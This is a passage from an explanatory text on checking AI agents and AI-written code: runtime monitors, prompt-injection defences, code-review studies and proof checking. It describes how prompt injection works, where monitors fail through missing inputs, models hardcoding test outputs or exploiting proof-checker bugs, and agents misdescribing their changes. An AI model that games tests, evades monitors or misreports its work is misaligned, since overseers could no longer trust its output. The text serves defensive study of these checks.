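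Ge and colleagues also tested how much it helps to let the model decide as it goes. In one version, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 inspected the scene and wrote a complete program that called the tools. These programs could respond to what the tools returned but ran without the model, and they succeeded in 12 of 50 attempts. When the same models chose each call after seeing the result of the last one, they succeeded in 28 of 50. A person can read a complete program before the robot moves. When the model chooses one call at a time, there is no full plan to read, so safety depends more on limits that apply while the robot is moving.

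## Limits enforced by the system that runs the program

Limits on a moving robot, or on a shop's payment system when a model calls `refund`, have to hold whatever the language model does next. *Runtime enforcement* means checking each action against fixed rules as the system runs, and blocking those that break them. For example, the payment system blocks a refund that breaks the rules, whether a language model or an employee requested it. Nobody has to understand the model for this to work. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, describes the approach as treating the model as an opaque component and supervising only its observable behaviour.

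### Permissions and permitted functions

The simplest limits apply regardless of an action's purpose. A *sandbox* is a closed-off environment in which a program can use only the resources it is given. If the operating system gives a program one folder and no network connection, the program can't send a file anywhere, whatever its code contains. Permissions work similarly. For example, a shop can give an agent a database account that can read orders but not change them.

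Permissions are coarse limits, because a program with permission to send e-mail can write to anyone. A list of permitted functions is narrower, and a list of permitted values for an argument is narrower still. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) tested a monitor that rejected any outgoing report whose destination was not on a list of approved web hosts. A call to a permitted function can still use the wrong data or come at the wrong time.

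### Where a value came from

Agents often read material from strangers, such as e-mails and web pages. In a *prompt injection*, text in that material acts on the model as if it were an instruction from the user. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, limits what such text can affect. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), it works like this:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a plan in restricted Python.
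2. An interpreter runs the plan and makes all the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs a fact from an untrusted document, a second model extracts it. This model cannot send instructions back to the first.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy receives the function, the arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny".

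Suppose a user asks such an agent to pay a plumber's invoice. Text in the invoice cannot add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads it. The invoice could still supply a wrong account number. A policy can require account numbers to come from the company's list of suppliers. The interpreter will then reject a number taken from an e-mail, even if it is correctly formatted.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends adding these checks to sandboxing because they consider where the data in each call came from. It also finds that the plan language, though a restricted form of Python, makes it hard to prove in advance where information can flow, because the types of values are settled only while the program runs and an error can redirect the program to different code. Languages such as FlowCaml check these flows before the program starts.

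### No refund before an identity check

Other rules concern the order of events. Suppose a shop wants no refund before an identity check. The executor keeps a *trace*, a list of the calls so far with their arguments and results, and applies this rule to it:

∀t (refund(t) → ∃t′ (t′ < t ∧ check(t′)))

or, in words, for every refund at a time t there is a successful identity check at some earlier time t′. This blocks an agent that starts with a refund. But the formula doesn't mention customers, so a check on customer A followed by a refund to customer B satisfies it. The shop can close this gap by requiring that the customer who passed the check own the refunded order:

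∀t (refund(t) → ∃t′ (t′ < t ∧ check(t′) ∧ customer(t′) = owner(t)))

| Events | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Refund to B | Blocked | Blocked |
| Check on A, refund to B | Allowed | Blocked |
| Check on B, refund to B | Allowed | Allowed |
| Impostor passes the check as B, refund to B | Allowed | Allowed |

The last two rows produce the same trace. A better identity check could separate them, but an ordering rule can't.

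Ferrando tested the same gap with an agent that needed approval for a computer incident before sending a report on it. One monitor tracked approvals and another checked each report's content and destination. Together they blocked all six unsafe reports and allowed both legitimate ones. When Ferrando removed the incident numbers from the first monitor's input, approval for incident A also counted for incident B, and one unsafe report went out. When that monitor received no record of approvals, it blocked the two legitimate reports as well. Ferrando proves that if two histories give a monitor identical input but require different answers, no monitor with that input can answer correctly for both.

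The shop also has to decide how a blocked refund attempt affects later requests. If the rule forbids even attempting a refund without an identity check, one early attempt breaks it permanently, and a monitor that blocks every violation will refuse all later refunds. If the rule covers only completed refunds, the agent can do the check and try again.

### Enforcing rules while the model writes

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that enforces rules of this kind. Developers write the rules in a small language with terms such as `Before` and `After`. One rule allows the model to look up an order only if the order exists and an earlier call successfully found the order's owner by e-mail address. Agent-C reads the owner from the shop's records, so it doesn't depend on what the model writes about ownership.

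The system first translates the rules into first-order logic. It then handles each tool call as follows:

1. The model writes the function's name and arguments under a grammar, and ordinary code checks the type of each argument.
2. Agent-C fetches the records that the rules mention and adds the proposed call to the trace.
3. The solver Z3 determines whether any continuation of this trace could satisfy the rules.
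4. If one could, the call runs. If not, Agent-C discards the call and the model writes another. After a set number of failures, the model receives an error message.

Step 3 includes possible continuations of the trace because later calls can satisfy some rules. If a program must close every file it opens, opening a file doesn't yet break the rule, because a later call can close it. But if an identity check must come before a refund, a refund without one breaks the rule immediately, because no later call can fix it.

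Agent-C can back up by a single argument or function name only if it has access to the model's token probabilities, which commercial providers don't fully expose. With those providers' models, it discards the whole reply and prompts again. Kamath and colleagues prove that in both cases, if the trace complies with the rules, it still complies after any tool call Agent-C returns is added. They assume that no other process changes the shop's records in the meantime.

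Agent-C was tested on τ-bench, a set of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which a language model plays the customer. All the agents had the shop's or airline's policy in their prompts. The table gives results first without Agent-C, then with it.

| Model and tasks | Followed the policy | Followed it and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
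| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |

The theorem predicts the 100% as long as the formal rules match the policy, so the last column is more informative. The improvement there probably comes from making the model choose again after a rejected call. On 17 further retail tasks where the simulated customer pursued something the policy forbids, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden actions in 29.4% of runs without Agent-C and in none with it. The checks increased Qwen3-32B's average time per ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

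### A guard function with a proof

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) starts from a request in ordinary language, such as "The agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses". A language model turns it into a *guard function*, a short Python program that receives the details of a proposed action and returns "allow" or "deny". The model also writes a contract, which states what must be true before and after the function runs.

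VeriGuard then checks the function in three stages. First, it lists ambiguities in the request for the user to resolve, or picks the most likely reading if no user is available. Next, it generates and runs tests. Finally, Nagini, a program verifier, tries to prove that the function meets its contract for every permitted input. If the tests or the proof fail, the model revises its work. Miculicich and colleagues call the result correct by construction, although the model writes the function before the proof is attempted, while in Green's method the program was extracted from the proof.

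When the agent runs, a language model reads the agent's text and extracts the inputs for the guard function, such as the list of recipients. The proof covers what the function does with that list but not whether the list is complete. It also doesn't cover whether the contract matches the request, which Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge the user has to check by hand. A guarantee's *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. VeriGuard's trusted base includes Nagini, Python and, in two places, a language model.

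On a benchmark of attacks against agents, VeriGuard reduced the average success rate of the attacks from between 50% and 64%, depending on the model, to 0%. A simpler defence, in which a language model checked whether each action broke the policy, also reduced it to 0%. But the agents completed more ordinary tasks under VeriGuard. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, they completed 63.3% under VeriGuard and 40.2% under the simpler defence, and with the other three models the gap was 12 to 17 points. When the researchers added VeriGuard's stages one at a time, the attack success rate reached 0% before they added the proof stage. The experiment therefore supports the use of guard functions, but it doesn't show what the proof adds. A proof can exclude errors that no attack in the benchmark triggered.

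### Temporal rules for robots

Engineers often write rules for robots in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Three rules for a kitchen robot might be:

- G ¬(moving ∧ person_near): at all times, the robot is not moving while a person is near.
- F stove_off: at some point, the stove is off.
- ¬pour U cup_in_place: a cup is in place at some point, and the robot does not pour before then.

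RoboGuard, the system in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), uses temporal logic to express conditions that must always hold, events that must eventually happen and the order of actions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the checks that can replace some costly trials on physical robots.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys several related systems. VerifyLLM checks a household robot's plan before the robot starts, five actions at a time, and finds problems such as missing prerequisites. Another system checks how a language model has divided tasks among several robots, looking for collisions and tasks in the wrong order. AgentSpec checks actions as they happen, using rules that each consist of a trigger, a condition and a response. It eliminated all hazardous actions in its tests with household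 agents, and each rule took milliseconds to evaluate.

ProbGuard intervenes when a violation becomes probable, before it happens. It learns from earlier runs how likely each situation is to lead to another. Its predictions are not certain, but they leave time to react. In driving tests it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead without a false alarm. In household tests it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks.

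All such rules depend on accurate inputs. A motor can report `moving` reliably, but `cup_in_place` probably comes from a camera and a trained detector. If the detector mistakes a bowl for a cup, the robot will pour into the bowl and the monitor will record no violation.

### Rules that are well formed but wrong

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and concluded that writing the rules is the main bottleneck. Models usually produce valid formulas, but the formulas often don't mean what was intended. On one benchmark of planning problems, 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations into the planning language PDDL were valid, but only 24.8% were correct. The best model trained for the task got 34.2% correct. The benchmark didn't test safety rules, and GPT-4o is an old model. The researchers gave these figures their lowest rating for certainty, as they did seven of their nine main findings.

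A wrong rule in an executor does more damage than a wrong answer to one question, because the executor applies the rule to every request. Agent-C's results are more encouraging. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy into formal rules, and Qwen3-8B then followed the policy and completed tasks exactly as often as with rules written by people. But this result covers one policy, and even rules written by people can leave something out. For example, τ-bench's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formula that Kamath and colleagues print accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its identifier, without checking that the customer already has that card.

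### Blocked actions and unfinished tasks

Blocking an agent's mistakes doesn't help a customer who is owed a refund if the agent then gives up. In an experiment reported in *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a verifier blocked up to 94% of forbidden actions, but agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely in most settings. The experiment used τ-bench and two fairly small open models. The verifier was also a language model, and after three rejections in a row the system let the last rejected action through, though this happened in fewer than 1.5% of runs.

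Dantas and colleagues attribute the low figure to agents looking for other unsafe routes after the verifier blocked them. But the agents safely completed only 0% to 2.6% of tasks without any verifier, and 0% to 4.7% with a verifier that had the policy's rules. Blocking therefore didn't cause the problem, though it did little to solve it. The 94% is also hard to reconcile with the finding that one model used invented or unsupported identifiers, such as customer numbers, in 93.7% of its retail runs. The verifier evidently missed many of these. Sah and colleagues suggest having ordinary code reject any identifier that doesn't appear in the results of earlier tool calls, which is a simple form of data-flow tracking.

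Verification also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. After a rejection, the agents failed to find a permitted alternative in nearly 85% of cases. Agent-C did better on the same benchmark, which suggests that the results depend on the models and the form of enforcement, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly.

Miculicich and colleagues measured how much the response to a violation matters, using Gemini 2.5 Flash:

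| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Explain, and also block the tool call | 0% | 63.3% |

An explanation helped the agent finish its work, but only blocking reliably stopped the attacks.

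### The exact guarantee

Runtime enforcement can guarantee only what the executor can observe and the rules can express. Ferrando states the guarantee precisely. Let L be the set of safe sequences of actions, where every beginning of a safe sequence is also safe. Let u be the sequence of completed actions and x the next proposed action. If the executor allows x only when u followed by x is in L, every completed sequence is safe. The empty sequence is safe to begin with, and each permitted action keeps it so. This requires four conditions:

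- Every action goes through the check. A refund that staff issue through a separate system is not covered.
- The executor finishes one action before it checks the next. Otherwise two simultaneous requests could both pass a limit of one refund per order.
- The check rejects every action that would make the sequence unsafe.
- If the check rejects an action, crashes or runs out of time, the action does not happen.

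The system can only guarantee that forbidden actions won't happen. An executor can stop a robot from pouring too early, but it can't make the robot turn off the stove. If a task ends with a required step missing, Agent-C can report the omission but can't make the model take the step.

The check adds little delay. In Ferrando's measurements, one monitor added about 0.3 milliseconds to a tool call, not counting the time a real monitor needs to evaluate its rules.

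If a shop's system meets all four conditions, it issues a refund only after an identity check on the order's owner. It can still mistakenly refund the second €4 coffee, because the rule doesn't check whether the charge was a duplicate. The shop could add a rule that compares the times of the two purchases, if its payment records include them.

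## Whether people read the code that models write

People can inspect nearly all the code that models write, because it is text, but that doesn't mean anyone has inspected a given program or understood it. A careful reader might notice that the shop's program refunds the second €4 coffee, while a manager could scroll through it, see a loop and a call to `refund`, and approve it without thinking of customers who buy the same thing twice.

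Most of the evidence comes from software development. Programmers usually propose a change as a *pull request*, a page that shows which lines the change would add and remove. Colleagues can comment on it, approve it or reject it before someone *merges* it into the shared code. Sites such as GitHub store the reviews and comments, so researchers can count them, but there is no record of people who read the code and wrote nothing.

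### Twice as many changes per reviewer

The amount of code to inspect has grown quickly. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-authored.

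The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. AI tools took over much of the work:

| Share of pull requests that received | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
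| A review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

People did more reviews in total than before, but most of the extra ones were approvals without comment. The median reviewer's approvals of this kind roughly doubled, while their reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. An approval without comment looks the same in the record whether the reviewer read the code carefully for an hour or glanced at the title.

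The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change did not rise. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But someone has to notice a fault before reverting the change that caused it, and the measure misses code that is becoming harder to maintain. The developers may also have given AI the safer changes.

### What review records show

Open-source projects have much lower review rates. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in fairly popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review. AI tools alone reviewed more than half of the rest, so people helped review only about 16% of the total.

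In the same data, among projects with pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's, which suggests that people were not neglecting machine-written code in particular. The very low overall figure comes from the other projects, where reviews of any kind were rarer.

In the shared projects, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with 2% on people's pull requests. The remaining comments include remarks like "thanks", so even those don't all show that somebody examined the code.

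*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests in 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI involvement. The rate was typically lower for those with AI involvement, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that it came from a few very productive people rather than a general habit. Comments per thousand lines of code fell for both kinds of pull request.

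Other researchers count how often developers change an agent's code before merging it. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), about three quarters of 6,819 accepted pull requests were merged unchanged. The projects' core developers modified 28.3% of those they accepted, and less frequent contributors modified 23.5%.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that developers merged 54.9% of accepted agent pull requests exactly as first submitted, but they also merged most human ones that way. Reviewers may have read the unmodified pull requests, since a reviewer who reads a correct program has no reason to change it. The developer may also have corrected the agent while it was working, before the pull request existed. If a reviewer found a serious fault and rejected the pull request, it would not be among the accepted ones. A modified pull request may still have gone unread,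 because a failed test can prompt a developer to fix a single line.

In a Sonar survey reported in ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'*, 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet fewer than half said they reviewed it before committing it. Sonar sells code review tools, so it benefits from alarming figures. Committing a change also only saves it to the project's history, so a colleague may still review it later. In a survey by another company, Cloudsmith, 67% of respondents said they actively reviewed code before deployment.

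### Watching people review

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, used an eye tracker to see what reviewers looked at, which neither records nor surveys show. They asked 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the output of a fictional AI tool and added the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others, so the researchers could separate the effect of the label from that of the code's quality.

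Participants looked at a 25-line passage for about 15 seconds (60%) longer when it was labelled, and at a six-line one for about 5 seconds (a third) longer. But their eyes moved across the code in jumps of the same length with or without the label. Longer jumps suggest skimming rather than reading line by line, so the researchers concluded that the reviews took longer without becoming more thorough. Many participants believed they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly.

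The length of a jump is only a rough guide, since someone who pauses longer on each line may be thinking harder about it. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not score whether anyone found them, so we don't know whether the extra time helped. Participants also knew their eyes were being tracked, which probably made them more careful than they would be with their tenth pull request of the day.

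Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review. Seven of them treated it as a requirement and checked whether the code did what the prompt asked. A reader must make this comparison to catch `12*24+37`, and can do so only if the request comes with the program.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve of the developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

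Many of the developers relied on substitutes for reading the code. They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it, looked at test results, or skimmed summaries and function names. These habits save a lot of time, partly because a developer who asks for a correction may have to review everything again in case the agent changed something else. But summaries can be wrong. Many of the work reports that Yang and colleagues checked were wrong, and *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) also cites research in which agents occasionally misdescribed their own changes.

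### Approving actions

Coding agents also run commands, open files and use the internet. A command can delete data or send a file to a stranger without leaving a trace in the code that colleagues later review. Many harnesses therefore ask the user for permission before certain actions, which gives the user a chance to inspect each one.

For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of the 202 who answered a question about code review, 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. But 61% of these careful reviewers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other users, and the difference could be due to chance.

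The survey covered seven types of action. Developers were most likely to approve requests without studying them when the model wanted access to the internet and connected tools, and 36% often did so. The share was lowest, at 21%, for requests to read passwords and other sensitive files. Wu and colleagues point out that approving a familiar, harmless command without studying it can be reasonable.

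However, the answers don't suggest that people limited this habit to harmless commands. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems approved actions without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action this way, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents.

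Developers who inspected *diffs*, which show line by line what has changed, were more careful with four types of action, including destructive commands. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. A permission prompt usually shows a command, and the user has to work out what it will do. Only 20% of developers kept or checked a log of the agent's actions, so few could catch a mistake afterwards.

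These findings are self-reported, and the researchers discarded almost two thirds of the 583 submissions as incomplete, careless or suspect. Records of behaviour differ somewhat from these reports. According to Wu and colleagues, Anthropic's data from millions of sessions with its coding agent show that experienced users switched on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Some people may have stopped judging each request in advance and started watching for trouble instead. In the survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary, whereas the developers interviewed a year earlier rarely did.

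### Code reviewed by other models

At the company He and colleagues studied, an AI tool was reviewing more pull requests than people were by the end of the study period. AI tools also wrote 72% of the review comments on agents' pull requests in the open-source data. Individual developers may work differently, since only 12% of those Wu and colleagues surveyed said they relied on another AI tool to review agent-written code.

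A model can review every line of every pull request, which people at that company no longer had time to do. It might well flag the question of whether two purchases of the same coffee are duplicates. But the reviewer is then another learned component, and its judgement is as hard to explain as the judgement of the model that wrote the code. One developer in the interviews gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the result more when they agreed. As with majority votes on translations, agreement rules out some random errors but not a misreading that both models share.

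The company's steady revert rate doesn't show how good the AI reviews were. They may have caught the faults that people would have caught, human reviews may have caught few faults to begin with, or faults that nobody has noticed yet may have got through.

Besides finding faults, review by people spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues. When an AI tool writes the review and a person approves the result without comment, it is possible that nobody has learned how the code works.

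### Understanding the result

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested what people know about code they produced with an agent. They asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web game. Half worked with an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and offered only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

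Students with the agent finished faster and produced better games. They then scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on 12 questions about their own code, which researchers conventionally call a large difference. In a final task, everyone had to add features with only the chatbot to help. The agent group did slightly better because its members started from better code. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of that code, the agent group did worse.

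Students who accepted the agent's changes file by file answered 78% of the comprehension questions correctly, while those who let changes through by sending the next prompt answered 62% correctly. The groups had only seven and six members, and the first group had known more about web programming beforehand. The first group still scored below the average of the students who had written their own code.

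Students answered from memory, apart from short snippets, whereas a reviewer has the code on the screen. Some questions were only about which functions their code contained. The agent group did worse on three of the four types of question, but not on the type about how the game would change if a given snippet changed, which is probably closest to what a reviewer has to judge. Nobody had told the students to expect questions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people learn less about code when an agent writes it for them, but weaker evidence that they couldn't understand it if they tried.

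Half of the professional developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they did not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. Understanding and reviewing code they had not written was the part of supervising agents that they most often found very demanding.

### Readers who cannot program

All these participants were software practitioners or computer science students, but many people who ask a model for a query or an analysis script are neither. Suppose the manager who wanted to know how much customer 7 had spent receives the SQL query along with the answer, 200 euros. A manager who doesn't know what `JOIN` does couldn't tell from the query that the order was doubled, just as they couldn't tell from the model's weights.

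One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues was in a milder version of this position, having released a feature in Go, a language new to that developer. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," the developer reported, but admitted to being no judge of Go. It is therefore doubtful how well the developer understood the code.

The web game experiment suggests why such cases may become common. Among students who used the agent, those who knew little about web programming made games as good as their more knowledgeable peers did, but understood their code less well. A good game was therefore no longer evidence that the student could check the code behind it.

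A mistake is still easier to find in the query than in the weights, because the manager can send the query to a colleague who knows SQL and could find the unnecessary `JOIN` in a minute. If no such colleague is available, intermediate results may help more than code. Users of VisProg corrected its mistakes by looking at the input and output of each step, and the manager might notice the same order listed twice in the joined table. Asking the model to explain the query is easier, but the explanation may repeat the mistake.

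### Choosing what to read

Developers may not be able to read all the code that models write, and trying to may not be sensible. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code. The open-source records show that human-written code often goes unreviewed too. A developer uses limited time well by skimming a prototype, relying on tests for routine changes and reading the payment code closely.

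Developers also have some reason to trust certain agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracked 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Developers reverted pull requests from OpenAI's current Codex agent, a successor to the model behind PAL and *Code as Policies*, about half as often as those from people. They reverted pull requests from the agent Devin about 1.3 times as often as those from people, and the revert rates for three other agents did not differ measurably from the rate for people. A team could reasonably review one agent's work more lightly than another's, though a low revert rate partly depends on someone having looked for faults.

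Selective review works only if people choose what to read by how much could go wrong. In the interviews, some developers did this, for example by closely reading code that other systems depend on. In the survey, however, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much independence they gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as documentation and security work, explained only 2.1%. Personal habit seems to matter more than the type of work, and developers on safety-critical systems were, if anything, quicker to approve actions.

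The tests also have to be good enough to replace reading, and someone has to check that they are. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' fixes meant to speed up slow software. Of 30 merged fixes that the researchers measured, 18 met their criterion for a real improvement, while nine made no significant difference or made matters worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests merged with the fix also passed on the old, slow code. Those tests may have confirmed that the software still worked, but passing them was not evidence that it was faster.

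## Checking programs by test and proof instead of reading them

A team that stops reading its programs needs another way to establish that they are fit to run. A test runs a program on chosen inputs, while a proof can cover every input. With either method, it matters less who wrote the program, so a stranger or a language model can submit one as long as a checker that people have reason to trust examines it.

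### An untrusted author and a trusted checker

In 1997 Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, worked out this principle for programs that arrive from elsewhere. One use was in the kernel, the core of an operating system, where a bad instruction could read any part of memory. Necula and Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had described the idea for kernels a year earlier. The method has five steps:

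1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, such as which memory addresses a program may read.
2. The author writes the program and attaches a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The receiver's software goes through the program's instructions and calculates a formula, the *verification condition*. If the formula is provable, the program is safe. For an instruction that loads the value at address r + 8, for example, the formula requires that the program be allowed to read r + 8.
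4. A proof checker confirms that the attached proof really proves this formula.
5. The program runs as often as the receiver likes, with no further checks.

The receiver calculates the formula from the program it is about to run, so an author can't pass off a proof about a different, harmless program. If someone alters the program or the proof on the way, the checker usually rejects it, and if it doesn't, the program is still safe.

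The method works because proofs are easy to check, even though they are hard to find. Necula's checking rules are so simple that a basic implementation takes "only a couple of pages of code". The guarantee depends on trusting that checker, the policy, the software that calculates the formula and the machine, but not the program's author. The programs can also be fast because they don't need a monitor's checks while they run. Packet filters select the network data an application needs, and hand-tuned filters with proofs ran ten times as fast as equivalent filters in an interpreted language that checked each memory access.

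Someone still had to find the proofs, and Necula doubted that this kind of verification would scale to programs of realistic size. Language models have changed that. *Prediction* (2025) calls writing proofs one of their best applications, because invented steps do no harm if the checker rejects them and the model tries again.

That reasoning assumes the checker has no flaws, but a model that makes very many attempts may find a flaw instead of a valid proof. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that people who discuss new proofs in Lean now consider whether a model could have exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the small core that checks each step. Running the proof through a second, independently written checker reduces this risk.

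### Clean source code and what runs

In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave the classic argument against relying on source code in a Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A processor doesn't run C source code. A compiler first translates it into a *binary*, a file of machine instructions. The C compiler was itself a C program, so each version compiled the next. Thompson described an attack in three stages:

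1. Change the compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice.
2. Change it again so that whenever it compiles a compiler, it inserts both changes.
3. Compile this version, install the binary, and delete both changes from the source code.

The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean, but every compiler built from it inherits the changes, and every new login program accepts the secret password. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." A reviewer who approves every line a language model wrote is in the same position, because the reviewer has checked the source code but not the binary.

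David A. Wheeler later developed a test for this attack called diverse double-compiling. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler contains no hidden change and compiling is repeatable, the final binary should match the suspect compiler's binary bit for bit. A hidden change could go undetected only if the unrelated compiler contained a matching one.

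Another reply is to prove properties of the binary itself, so that the compiler no longer has to be trusted. The proofs for the operating system kernel seL4 extend to the binary, which the seL4 project considers a massive reduction in the proofs' assumptions. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof that covers a Linux process from start to finish on x86, the family of processors in most PCs and servers. Keles adds that one model of a processor can be used for programs written in many programming languages.

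But the models of the processor and of Linux remain in the trusted base, and Keles points out that both need checking. Thompson had warned that the same trick would be harder to detect the lower it was in the machine. Ordinary bugs can also be in software that a proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes random testing of a verified version of zlib, a compression library, which exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software the verified program needed to run.

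### A function that passes every test

Tests are much cheaper than proofs. Suppose the bakery's programmer lists three days with known sales and asks for a function that calculates how many rolls the bakery sold. A model could write:

```
def rolls_sold(trays, per_tray, unsold):
    known = {(12, 24, 37): 251, (10, 24, 0): 240, (5, 20, 8): 92}
    return known.get((trays, per_tray, unsold), 0)
```

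All three tests pass, but the function contains no arithmetic. It looks up the expected output for each tested day and returns 0 for any other day. Programmers call this *special-casing* the tests. Anyone reading the code would notice it at once, but the tests were supposed to make reading the code unnecessary.

A function based on an honest misreading of the task can also pass the tests. If the bakery had sold everything on all three days, a function that added the unsold rolls would have given the right totals. Training that scores programs only by their test results rewards both functions as highly as a correct one.

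The hardcoded programs in the study by Amonkar and colleagues did much the same. Special-casing in real software is usually less blatant. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious security flaws (*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). A repair counted as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and caused no wrong changes in behaviour. Both models had low success rates. Some repairs blocked only some of the exploits, and others added fragile checks that passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. The flaws were complex and some prompts contained incorrect information, so routine repairs may go better.

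A programmer can keep some tests hidden from the model, which then can't store their outputs. Another remedy is to test general rules instead of examples. For the bakery, one more unsold roll should always lower sales by one:

rolls_sold(t, p, u + 1) = rolls_sold(t, p, u) − 1

In *property-based testing*, software checks such a rule on many random inputs. The look-up function fails almost immediately, because 0 does not equal 0 − 1, and the function with the wrong sign fails on every input.

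Models can also propose the rules. Anthropic built an agent that inferred general rules from code and tested whether the code followed them, and it found bugs in widely used Python packages such as NumPy and Pandas. The researchers validated the findings extensively by hand before reporting them. Some validation is necessary because a model may infer a rule that the developers never intended.

### Proofs about every input

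Security engineers often use *fuzzing*, in which software feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. Fuzzing finds many bugs but can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. A ten-byte input has 256¹⁰ possible values, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 38 million years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that turned fuzz tests into theorems. The project covered 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the terms. Each of 239 entry points is a small test program that passes its input to a library. For each one, Claude proved a statement of the form

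∀x (size(x) < 64 MB → the program exits normally on input x)

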